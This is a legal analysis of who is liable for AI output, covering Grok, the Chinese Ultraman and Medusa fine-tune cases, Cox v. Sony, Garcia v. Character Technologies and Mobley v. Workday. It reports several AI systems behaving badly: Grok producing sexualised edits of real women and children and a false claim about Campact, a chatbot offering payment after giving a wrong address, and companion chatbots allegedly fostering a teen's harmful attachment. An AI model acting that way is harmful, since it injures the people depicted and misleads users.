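Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly through its own account on the social network X. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court barred xAI from spreading a false statement about the campaign group Campact through that account, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Grok had claimed that taxpayers fund the group, heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports. The preliminary injunction came eight months before the Munich ruling and had a similar effect, requiring xAI to prevent Grok from repeating the claim.

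A more serious case began in late December 2025, when X users discovered that they could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person to show her in a bikini or almost naked, and Grok would post the result. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. xAI had trained the model, ran the Grok account and had owned X since March 2025, so one group was the developer, the deployer and the platform.

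The first weeks of January 2026 show how quickly the group could act:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation |
| 9 January | X limits image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that it will stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
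| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act |

By 5 January at the latest, the company knew which requests produced the images and what the results looked like, which is more specific than knowing that some people misuse a service. It also knew enough to act, since X announced a filter against the whole class of requests nine days after Ofcom first contacted it. The episode suggests that a provider notified of a well-defined tendency could have a duty to change its system, even if the notice does not list every illegal output.

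The restriction to subscribers is awkward for the company because it reduced the number of people who could make the images but still let paying users make them. It also shows that X could control who used the tool without changing the model's behaviour.

The *GEMA* reasoning fits this case less well. A person who asks for a picture of a neighbour in a bikini knows what the result will be, so the user is clearly a wrongdoer too. The provider's responsibility comes instead from its ability to refuse a recognisable kind of request. Both can be liable, because control by one does not remove control by the other.

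The regulators relied on duties that do not depend on notice of a particular image. The Commission's proceedings concerned whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it introduced Grok's functions in the EU. A regulator enforcing this kind of duty does not have to prove that the company knew of the danger, because the company has to look for it in advance.

The hosting exemption could still apply to copies. If a user downloads one of these images and posts it from a personal account, X is storing something a user provided. The exemption might then protect X for the copy until X receives a notice, but not for the original that Grok made and posted.

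### A supplier behind the deployer

In the Google, OpenAI and Grok cases, the company or group that offered the system to the public had also developed the model, so the courts did not have to choose between a developer and a separate deployer. *Moffatt* comes closer to presenting that choice, but the passenger sued only the airline.

The Munich court's reasons would only partly apply to a deployer that rents a model. Like Google, the deployer introduces the AI and offers it to users, but it shares influence over the algorithms with the developer, which controls the weights. A court would probably still hold the deployer responsible, since the answer appears under its name. The deployer can also take the precaution that the court expected of Google, by having its scaffold compare each answer with the web pages it draws on. If the model answers from its training alone, there are no such pages,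 and the deployer has fewer ways to find an error.

The court's concern about victims with nobody to sue is not a reason to hold the developer liable either, because the victim can sue the deployer once the deployer is liable for the statement. But an injunction against that deployer does not stop the same model from generating the accusation in other companies' products. Suppose a bank, an insurer and a news website all use one hosted model, and it produces false statements to their customers that a local builder has a fraud conviction. The builder may need three injunctions, although the developer might be able to correct the model or add a filter for all three companies.

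The builder would need a separate legal ground to hold the developer responsible for statements that other companies published. A deployer that has paid damages would likewise need a contractual or other legal claim against its supplier. *Moffatt* gives no guidance on either claim because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal decided the case without it.

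## Platforms that host user-made fine-tunes: the Ultraman and Medusa cases in China

In three Chinese copyright cases from 2024 and 2025, rights holders sued over AI-generated pictures of well-known characters. In two of them, users had fine-tuned a model on pictures of the character and shared the result on a platform, so the courts had to decide what a platform should know about fine-tunes that users make with its tools.

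### How a user trains a LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change a million numbers. A LoRA of rank 8 instead learns two narrow tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The software adds the product of these two tables to the original table. The LoRA file is easy to share, but it does nothing without a compatible base model.

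Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe how one of the platforms works. A user uploads pictures of a character, chooses a base model, adjusts the settings and starts training. The user can then publish the finished LoRA with a cover picture and samples. Other users select the base model, add the LoRA and type a prompt to get new pictures of the same character.

The user provides the pictures and decides whether to publish the resulting LoRA. The platform provides almost everything else, including the base model, the training tool, the gallery where people find LoRAs and the recommendations that promote some of them.

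### The Hangzhou Ultraman case

Ultraman is the hero of a Japanese science-fiction franchise. In February 2024 a Shanghai company that holds rights in the character sued the operator of an image platform. Chen (2025), in *News Release*, calls the platform Tentacle AI, a literal translation of its Chinese name. Users had trained LoRAs on Ultraman, and the platform showed the LoRAs and the pictures made with them on its homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The Shanghai company claimed RMB 300,000 for copyright infringement and unfair competition.

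The operator relied on China's "safe harbour", a notice-and-removal rule similar to the EU's hosting exemption. It argued that it had only integrated other people's open-source models and that users had supplied all the training pictures. According to the law firm CMS, the operator also argued that its tools were neutral and had many lawful uses, and that its user agreement and removal procedure met its obligations.

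The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted part of this defence on 25 September 2024. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* gives the court's reasoning in English. The court found that the platform had not infringed copyright directly, because there was no evidence that it had provided the pictures jointly with its users. The platform also did not necessarily have to review training pictures in advance. It was liable only if it was at fault for the users' infringement. The court found it at fault because it should have known about the infringement and had not taken reasonable care to prevent it. The court awarded RMB 30,000 (about US$4,200), including expenses.

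The infringement was easy to see because Ultraman is famous and the covers and samples on the platform's own pages showed the character. The court also considered that the platform had adapted the open-source model for particular uses, dealt directly with end users, charged membership fees and rewarded people for publishing models. The court thought a company in this position should understand what its service produces in those uses.

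Another factor was how predictable the results were. A provider usually cannot tell what each user will generate, because the output is partly random, but an Ultraman LoRA reliably reproduces the character's features, and any number of people can reuse it. The platform could therefore foresee infringing pictures before anyone typed a prompt.

The court also looked at the platform's precautions. The user agreement said the platform would not review uploads, and Hogan Lovells adds that the evidence did not clearly show a prominent complaint channel. After it was sued, the platform blocked the content and began reviewing uploads for intellectual property. The court took this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier.

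The platform was found to have no duty to review uploads, but it was also criticised for refusing to review them. These findings are consistent if the platform did not have to search everything it stored but could not ignore what it displayed on its homepage.

The claimant appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling, probably on 30 December 2024. CMS, Hogan Lovells and Ma and colleagues all give that date, but Song and Wang give 20 December. The appeal court dealt mainly with the unfair competition claim and rejected it, partly because the platform had taken preventive measures after the lawsuit began.

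The platform had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, stop offering those LoRAs and take effective measures against further infringement. The first court refused to order it to delete all Ultraman material because, as Chen explains, some uses of the character are lawful, such as study and research.

### Why a fine-tune suits a knowledge test

A character LoRA is much easier to identify in a notice than a chatbot's tendency to give false answers. It has a name, a page and an uploader, so a rights holder can report the exact file. Its main purpose is to draw one character, so a platform that knows about the file also knows roughly what it will produce. Deleting the file stops people from making new pictures with it, at least on that platform.

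This reasoning would be weaker for a fine-tune with many uses. For example, a LoRA might give pictures the look of 1980s animation and occasionally draw a protected character. Its cover and name might show nothing illegal, and deleting it would also prevent a lot of lawful work.

In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the marketplace lost its neutral status because it promoted sellers' offers, whereas the Hangzhou court treated the homepage mainly as evidence of what the platform should have noticed.

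### The Medusa case

On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai reached the opposite result for another platform. The OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* reprints Chinese press reports of the case. A user named Li used the platform's tool to train a LoRA on more than twenty images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The LoRA passed an automated review, and Li published it for others to use.

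The court held Li liable for copying the character and making it available online, and ordered Li to pay RMB 30,000 in damages and RMB 20,000 in costs. It found that the platform had taken no part in collecting the images or in training, publishing or using the LoRA, and that it had taken reasonable care.

The case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* lists the judgment as effective, so an ordinary appeal should no longer be possible. The comparison with Hangzhou is less certain because the court had not published the full judgment when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Intellectual Property 2026*.

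| | Hangzhou platform | Shanghai platform |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Platform only | Platform and the user who trained the LoRA |
| Display | Ultraman on the homepage and under "Recommendations" and "IP Works" | An "anime zone"; the claimant also alleged that the platform recommended infringing LoRAs |
| Terms for users | Said the platform would not review uploads | Notices to users and clauses protecting intellectual property |
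| Complaints | No clearly prominent channel | A complaint mechanism |
| Review of uploads | Began after the lawsuit | Automated review before publication |
| Response to the lawsuit | Blocked content and began reviews | Removed all Medusa models, updated its keyword filter and informed an overseas platform |
| Result for the platform | Contributory liability | No liability |

The characters' fame probably does not explain the difference, because Medusa comes from *Battle Through the Heavens*, the first online novel on its publishing site to pass 100 million clicks. The platforms' income might matter more, but the reports give no details of how the Shanghai platform earned money from LoRAs.

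### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

The earliest of the three rulings, from the Guangzhou Internet Court on 8 February 2024, concerned a chatbot website that the published judgment calls "Tab". Users typed a request containing the word "Ultraman", without training anything, and the website returned a picture it had obtained from another company's image service through an API.

HFG's *Ultraman Defeats AI Generated Copies* reports that Tab blamed this supplier, but the court regarded Tab itself as a provider under China's interim rules on generative AI. It held that Tab had directly infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, and awarded RMB 10,000.

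The orders matched what Tab could control. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*, Tab had to prevent further Ultraman pictures with technical measures such as keyword filters, but it did not have to remove Ultraman from the training data because it had not trained the model. A filter on one word was not enough, because users could still get the pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of a character in the series (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Awaken the warrior of light What lessons can we learn from Ultraman*, 2024).

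Damages depended on whether Tab was at fault. Mondaq's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable of Copyright Infringement* explains that Tab had no complaint mechanism, did not warn users about possible infringement and did not clearly label its pictures as AI-generated.

Tab seems to have had less control over its model than the Hangzhou platform, yet only Tab was a direct infringer. The main difference is that no user had given Tab's system pictures of the character. A user who types a famous name contributes much less than one who collects and uploads training material, so more of the responsibility falls on the service that supplies the picture.

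The ruling is harder to reconcile with the principle that Li and colleagues draw from the three cases, which is that a platform is directly liable only if it provides infringing training data, directly controls the generation of content or colludes with users. Tab had not trained the model, and the reports mention no collusion. Under this principle, Tab therefore seems directly liable only if passing prompts to a rented model counts as controlling the output.

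### Prevention or paperwork

Both platforms that hosted LoRAs evidently could have prevented at least some of the infringement, since each removed the material and tightened its checks after the lawsuit. The Hangzhou court treated these steps as evidence of an earlier failure, while the Shanghai court treated them as a proper response. The platforms' ability to prevent infringement therefore does not explain the different results.

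Some of the Shanghai platform's measures probably had little effect on uploads. A contract clause about intellectual property is unlikely to stop someone who deliberately takes images from a television series. The platform's automated review could have stopped Li, but it let the LoRA through. The platform updated the filter's keywords only after the claimant sued.

A complaint channel is more useful because it lets a rights holder identify a particular LoRA to the platform without going to court. Once notified, the platform has actual knowledge and little excuse for delay. The lack of a clear channel is therefore a good reason to treat the Hangzhou platform more strictly.

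The way the platforms displayed LoRAs could be a better reason still. A company that puts Ultraman on its homepage has an obvious opportunity to see it and can easily remove it. The lawyer Cheng Nian, quoted in press reports collected by the OECD, thinks a platform may even become a content provider if it opens a section for a particular character. The Shanghai platform's anime zone was broader than that. But the claimant also alleged that the platform recommended infringing LoRAs, and it is unclear whether the court found this untrue or considered it unimportant.

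On the published facts, the courts distinguished between the platforms mostly by how much care they had taken before the lawsuit, and judged that care largely by whether certain procedures existed. This is better than ignoring precautions, but it gives a platform almost as much credit for a filter that fails as for one that works. A court could instead ask how many LoRAs of well-known characters the filter caught and how quickly the platform dealt with complaints. The reports of these cases don't include those figures.

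The damages are also too small to encourage much prevention. The Hangzhou court awarded RMB 30,000, a tenth of what the claimant asked for, and a platform with many paying members might spend more than that on a good review system. Complying with the order to prevent further infringement may have cost the platform more than the damages did.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidance of 2026

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, known as the Opinions. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the Opinions guide judges in applying existing law but do not create new law. A claimant must prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider, among other things, how far each party could foresee and control the risk.

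The Hangzhou Internet Court had already applied a fault test to the output of a provider's own chatbot in January 2026. *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* (Liang) describes a chatbot that gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and then offered to pay RMB 100,000 if it was mistaken. The user sued the company that developed and ran the chatbot, and the court dismissed the claim. A provider in China therefore does not owe damages merely because its system generated a false statement.

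For harm to reputation, privacy and other personality rights, the Opinions apply the safe harbour to generative AI by analogy. A provider that receives a notice must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the system from generating the content. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every result but can act once they are notified. A user who deliberately induces the harmful output may also be liable.

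Copyright has a separate provision, Article 12. According to a Beijing newspaper report, *最高法发布重要《意见》* (孟, 2026), the judge Li Jian said at the press conference that each party's responsibility should match its ability to control the result and its duty of care. Courts should weigh the technology and business model, each party's role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, the precautions taken and the profits.

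These factors resemble those in the Hangzhou judgment. If liability depended only on how a platform responds to notices, the Hangzhou platform would have had a stronger defence, because it blocked the content once it was sued. Article 12, however, lets a court ask why the platform did nothing earlier. The Opinions do not appear to rank the factors, so two courts could reach different results on similar facts.

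Judge Li also described a rule of evidence that should help claimants. A rights holder must first show that the AI system produced the picture and that the picture is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model works.

### The base model's developer

None of the three courts ruled on the liability of a developer that was separate from the company serving the public. In Guangzhou, the API supplier was not a defendant. In Shanghai, press reports describe the platform company as the provider of the image model, so it may also have been the developer. The company won, which suggests that supplying a model and a training tool does not by itself make a company responsible for a user's fine-tune.

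The Hangzhou court mentioned the developers of open-source models only to explain why the platform owed more care than they did. The platform served end users and profited from particular uses, while the developers provided a general foundation. Hogan Lovells notes that the court did not say how to divide liability between the platform and the other parties. CMS reports that the court favoured a lenient standard for using protected works in training and a stricter one for output, which also tends to place responsibility on companies closer to the user.

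This is reasonable if the ability to draw the character comes from the user's pictures. A developer that published its weights months earlier cannot see those pictures or remove the LoRA. The argument is weaker if the base model can already draw Ultraman, as the model behind Tab could. Even after deleting every Ultraman LoRA, a platform might then have to rely on word filters, which users can get around.

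The law professor Xiong Qi suggests a stronger remedy in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces protected content, a platform could be required to change the model's parameters. A platform that runs an open model could do this by retraining its own copy, but a company like Tab depends on a supplier that holds the weights, so an effective order would have to cover the supplier.

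The Opinions give some open-source developers more protection. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the Chinese courts' newspaper 人民法院报, judges may find that a developer is not liable if it provided code modules free as open source and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. It is unclear whether model weights count as code modules. If they do, a developer could qualify for this protection by disclosing a risk, even if it might have been able to reduce that risk before release.

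The Supreme People's Court also left open how the law should treat training on copyrighted works without permission, because opinions differed too much during drafting. A rights holder who wants to sue the developer over the base model's training therefore has no settled national rule to rely on.

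## US courts on suppliers: Cox v. Sony and the suit against Google over Character.AI

Two recent US cases concern companies that supplied a technology but did not run the final product or commit the wrong themselves. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court decided that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement, even though it had received more than 163,000 notices of infringement. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let a mother's suit against Google proceed over a chatbot app that another company had built and operated.

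### Cox and its customers

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other record companies used a firm called MarkMonitor to find people sharing music illegally and trace them to IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and a subscriber who attracted 13 notices could lose service permanently. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in this period but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement MarkMonitor identified.

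A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court set the award aside because it rejected one of the verdict's two grounds, vicarious liability. It found that Cox did not profit directly from infringement, since customers paid a flat monthly fee. It upheld the other ground, contributory liability, because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

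On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision too. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined the majority opinion. The majority held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, such as advertising. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement and people mostly use the internet lawfully.

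### The older knowledge rule

For more than 50 years, American appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces this rule to a 1971 ruling. By 2007, one appeals court had adapted it to online services. An operator was liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could take simple measures against it, and continued to provide access. This test was close to the EU's rule for hosts that receive a notice.

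The two routes that remain come from earlier Supreme Court cases. In 1984 the Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch it later. In *Grokster* (2005) it held that file-sharing companies could be liable. They had sought out former users of Napster, an earlier service known for piracy, and they earned more advertising revenue the more people used their software. They had also not tried to filter out infringing files, but the Court said this alone would not have been enough to make them liable.

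Ochoa's main criticism is that the *Cox* majority treated a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no further involvement after the sale, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can stop serving a customer once it learns that the customer is infringing.

The same difference exists between publishing a model's weights and hosting the model. Under the older rule, a developer that hosted its model and ignored a precise notice of infringement was more likely to be liable than one whose weights other people had downloaded. Since *Cox*, neither is contributorily liable merely because it knows that some users infringe.

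Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept aiding and abetting as a third route to liability, under which a court can infer intent if the supplier knew that a particular wrong was practically certain. She sided with Cox because the notices identified only a connection, which might serve a family, a university residence or thousands of customers of a smaller provider. The developer of a hosted model would find this argument harder to make, because it usually knows which account sent a request and can read the request. Under the majority's rule, this knowledge matters only if there is also evidence of inducement or tailoring.

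Sotomayor also warned that Cox could now stop responding to notices. Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbour if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but a provider that faces no realistic risk of liability has little reason to seek that protection. Ochoa expects companies that host material to keep their removal procedures anyway, because the safe harbour also protects them against other kinds of copyright claim.

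### The claims that Cox leaves open

*Cox* does not protect a developer that infringes copyright itself. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so a developer can be liable for copying books to train a model, and possibly for the pictures or text that the model produces. Copyright owners therefore have a strong reason to argue that the developer, not the user who typed the prompt, made the copy, as the Munich court found in *GEMA v OpenAI*.

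The Court also did not address vicarious liability, which depends on supervision and direct profit. Ochoa notes that most courts have treated the power to end a customer's access as enough control, and any developer that hosts its model has that power. The flat-fee argument that worked for Cox would help a developer that sells general subscriptions, but it would be less convincing if many people subscribed because the model could draw famous film characters.

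In trade mark law, by contrast, a 1982 Supreme Court decision makes a supplier liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trade mark. Ochoa points out that the Court rejected almost the same test for copyright, and expects defendants to challenge it. For now, if a customer uses an image generator to make counterfeit packaging, the generator's supplier might face a knowledge-based claim over the logo but not over the copyrighted drawing next to it.

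Claims for personal injury are outside *Cox* as well, because the ruling interprets copyright law.

### AI copyright cases since Cox

The New York Times, the Daily News and the publisher Ziff Davis dropped their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by its users. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the judge refused to let the two newspapers add new contributory infringement claims against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause. Since the claimants had dropped the old claims themselves, the judge did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. An earlier post on the same blog, *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026), predicts that most similar claims will fail because the technology has substantial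 lawful uses.

Claimants have done better when they focused on one tool. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors complained about scripts that NVIDIA gave its customers to download and prepare The Pile, a training dataset that allegedly included pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA compared its whole software toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the court looked only at the scripts, which the authors said had no purpose except to speed up infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the contributory claim survived on both grounds, inducement and tailoring. The court inferred knowledge from the allegation that NVIDIA had trained its own models on the same dataset.

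Much therefore depends on what a court treats as the service. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, but its developer may also publish sample code, templates and fine-tuned versions, and a court could examine each separately. A LoRA that only draws Ultraman would be harder to defend than the platform that hosts it, although the Hangzhou court recognised that pictures of Ultraman can be lawful.

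The court dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA but allowed the authors to amend it. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books. This distinction should also help developers that publish weights and cannot police the copies.

A company's marketing can be evidence that it induced infringement. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They alleged that MiniMax advertised with clips of their characters and sponsored tutorials on making videos such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, according to the law firm Offit Kurman. On 22 May 2026 a judge let both the direct and the secondary claims continue (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026). The image company Midjourney has cited *Cox*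 in asking a federal court in California to narrow a similar suit. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

One early ruling seems to bring back part of the knowledge test. Six days after *Cox*, a California judge let a photographer's case against Twitter proceed. The photographer had sent the company more than 100 notices about specific pictures and alleged that it did nothing. In a footnote, the judge distinguished the earlier case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that a company that ignores concrete notices may face a viable claim. But this is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. Ochoa notes that, read literally, *Cox* requires an affirmative step to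 promote infringement, even if the company knows about specific files. Until an appeals court decides the point, an AI developer would still be unwise to ignore precise notices.

### The allegations against Google

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, started using it in April 2023, became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

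In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim.

Garcia's account of Google's role began before Character Technologies existed, when its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused because of its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. The founders left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

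In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the start-up with cloud computing and received a convertible note, which is debt that can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to the start-up's model. Google also rehired the founders.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and later told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed "any component part of it".

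### The component-parts doctrine

Under the component-parts doctrine, a company that supplies a part for another company's product is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. For example, if a toymaker puts an ordinary electric motor in a dangerous toy, the company that sold the motor is not liable just for the sale, but it might be if its engineers helped design the toy around the motor.

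The court first had to identify a part that Google supplied. It said Google would not count as a supplier merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to developing the app, and the court accepted this as enough for now.

The court relied on the cloud agreement in assessing Google's participation in integrating its technology. Garcia alleged that Character.AI could not have existed as a product without Google's processors. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not count as substantial participation. The alleged defect was that the chatbots imitated humans so closely that Sewell attached too much meaning to what they wrote.

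The argument about cloud computing is the weakest part of the order. A chatbot needs processors to run, but it also needs electricity, and neither determines whether it claims to be a real person. If renting out computing power counted as designing the product, the cloud company could be liable in Florida as a component manufacturer, even though it comes closest to a neutral host under EU law. Google's alleged contribution of model technology is a better basis for the claim because it could have affected how the chatbots behaved.

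The doctrine applies only to products, and the court accepted Character.AI as a product only for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The defendants also argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech, but the court said it was not prepared to hold that at such an early stage.

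### Aiding and abetting

Garcia's second theory was that Google aided and abetted a wrong by Character Technologies. This claim requires an underlying wrong, actual knowledge of it and substantial assistance. A supplier that did not know about the wrong is not liable on this ground, even if it should have known or was reckless in not knowing.

Google argued that strict product liability does not require anyone to know about a defect, so a helper could not have the required knowledge of the wrong. The court disagreed because a helper may still know that another company is distributing a defective product.

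The court thought Google might have had this knowledge, because its employees had researched the dangers of its models and its internal reports allegedly described LaMDA's defects. But it is a large step from knowing about defects in its own model to knowing about defects in another company's app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not yet consider what Google did to correct the problems after 2021, or what Character Technologies changed. Google might have believed the danger had been dealt with, and evidence of this could have defeated the claim later.

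*Garcia* is unusually favourable to claimants on the open question of whether knowing a model's tendency counts as actual knowledge. The court accepted that research on the risks of an earlier model was enough to allege actual knowledge. If other courts agree, developers will have another reason not to look for problems, because their own safety research could become evidence against them.

In considering whether Google had assisted Character Technologies, the court had to distinguish *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use services open to everyone. The court found Google's position different because its cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers and Google had allegedly adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

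The negligence claim combined the knowledge and control tests. A defendant in Florida has a duty of care if it creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control that risk. The court found that "Defendants" met these conditions by releasing the app, but it did not separately consider what Google could have changed about the app. Google's ability to make changes would probably have been one of the main disputes at a trial.

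### How the case ended

Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case.

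No jury therefore decided whether Google had supplied a component or knew of a defect, and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. The order still matters to suppliers because, once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the claimant can usually demand internal documents, which gives the supplier a reason to settle even if it expects to win.

### A general-purpose model as a component

The component-parts doctrine depends on being able to tell whether a part is defective apart from the finished product. That is easy with a cracked valve, but a general-purpose model is difficult to judge on its own because one that readily plays a fictional character may be excellent for a game and dangerous for a lonely teenager.

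A claimant would have the best chance with a flaw that appears across many uses and that the deployer cannot reasonably correct, such as a tendency to encourage self-harm in long conversations whatever the deployer's instructions. If the problem appears only after a deployer tells the model to act as a devoted romantic partner, the model may be a sound part in a badly designed product. Fine-tuning makes this harder to judge, because the claimant would need to test both the original model and the altered one.

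The second branch depends on how closely the developer worked with the deployer. Providing ordinary documentation and API access probably does not amount to substantial participation, since joint design work on a car seat did not. A developer that trained a special version of its model for a companion app, wrote its standing instructions and helped choose its safeguards would be much more exposed to liability.

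Hosted models do not fit this branch well. A seat maker has finished its work when the car leaves the factory, but the developer of a hosted model still runs the model and can change it at any time. A court might treat the developer's continuing power to add a filter as participation in the product. But the doctrine concerns the developer's role in the design, and a power the developer never used is not obviously a contribution to that design. Negligence law seems better suited, because it lets a court consider directly whether the developer should have acted.

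The court's comment about public technology probably gives developers of open weights limited protection, because publishing a file that the deployer runs is different from publishing a method that others imitate.

### Mobley v. Workday: delegated decisions

A supplier may also be liable because its customer has delegated a decision to it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used hiring software from Workday. Every employer turned him down, and he sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination.

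US discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use while making the decision itself.

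Judge Lin was concerned that otherwise no one might be liable for intentional discrimination. She imagined a vendor that secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor would not be the graduates' employer. She dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which cover practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on a preliminary basis as a collective action, which other rejected applicants over 40 could join.

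Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. Mobley's argument is weaker if employers actually review each recommendation. But if the software rejects people before anyone at the employer sees their applications, Workday has taken over part of the employer's role.

This test divides an AI supply chain more clearly than the component-parts doctrine does. Suppose Workday built its screening tool on another company's language model. The employers would have delegated the decision to Workday, and the model's developer might not know that its model was screening job applicants, so the developer would probably not be the employers' agent. But the test applies only where a statute makes agents liable, so it would not help Garcia.

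### Why the same supplier can win one case and face trial in another

A developer might offer a hosted general-purpose model on standard terms, and a company might use it in a homework app. The developer might then learn from complaints that pupils can get the full text of modern poems, and that the model sometimes encourages self-harm in long conversations.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | The developer's likely position |
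|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement | Inducement, or a service with no substantial lawful use | Probably not liable, despite the complaints |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | Ability to supervise the infringer and direct profit from the infringement | Depends partly on whether the poems attract paying customers |
| Defective component | A defect in the model that caused the injury | Could face trial, whatever it knew |
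| Integration of a sound component | Substantial participation in the app's design | Probably not liable on standard terms |
| Aiding and abetting the injury | Actual knowledge of the app company's wrong and substantial assistance | Probably not liable for a routine service |

The contributory copyright claim holds the developer liable for a pupil's infringement, and after *Cox* it requires proof of the developer's intent. The defective-component claim concerns the developer's own model, so the claimant does not have to prove what the developer knew or intended, as under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Even in copyright, *Cox* does not protect the developer if a court decides that the developer itself made the copies of the poems.

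The two courts also differed in how free they were to extend the law. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the Supreme Court was unwilling to go beyond its precedents. Judges developed much of injury law themselves, and the Florida court was willing to apply it to a chatbot. Congress could change either position, and some pending federal bills would set liability rules for developers and deployers.

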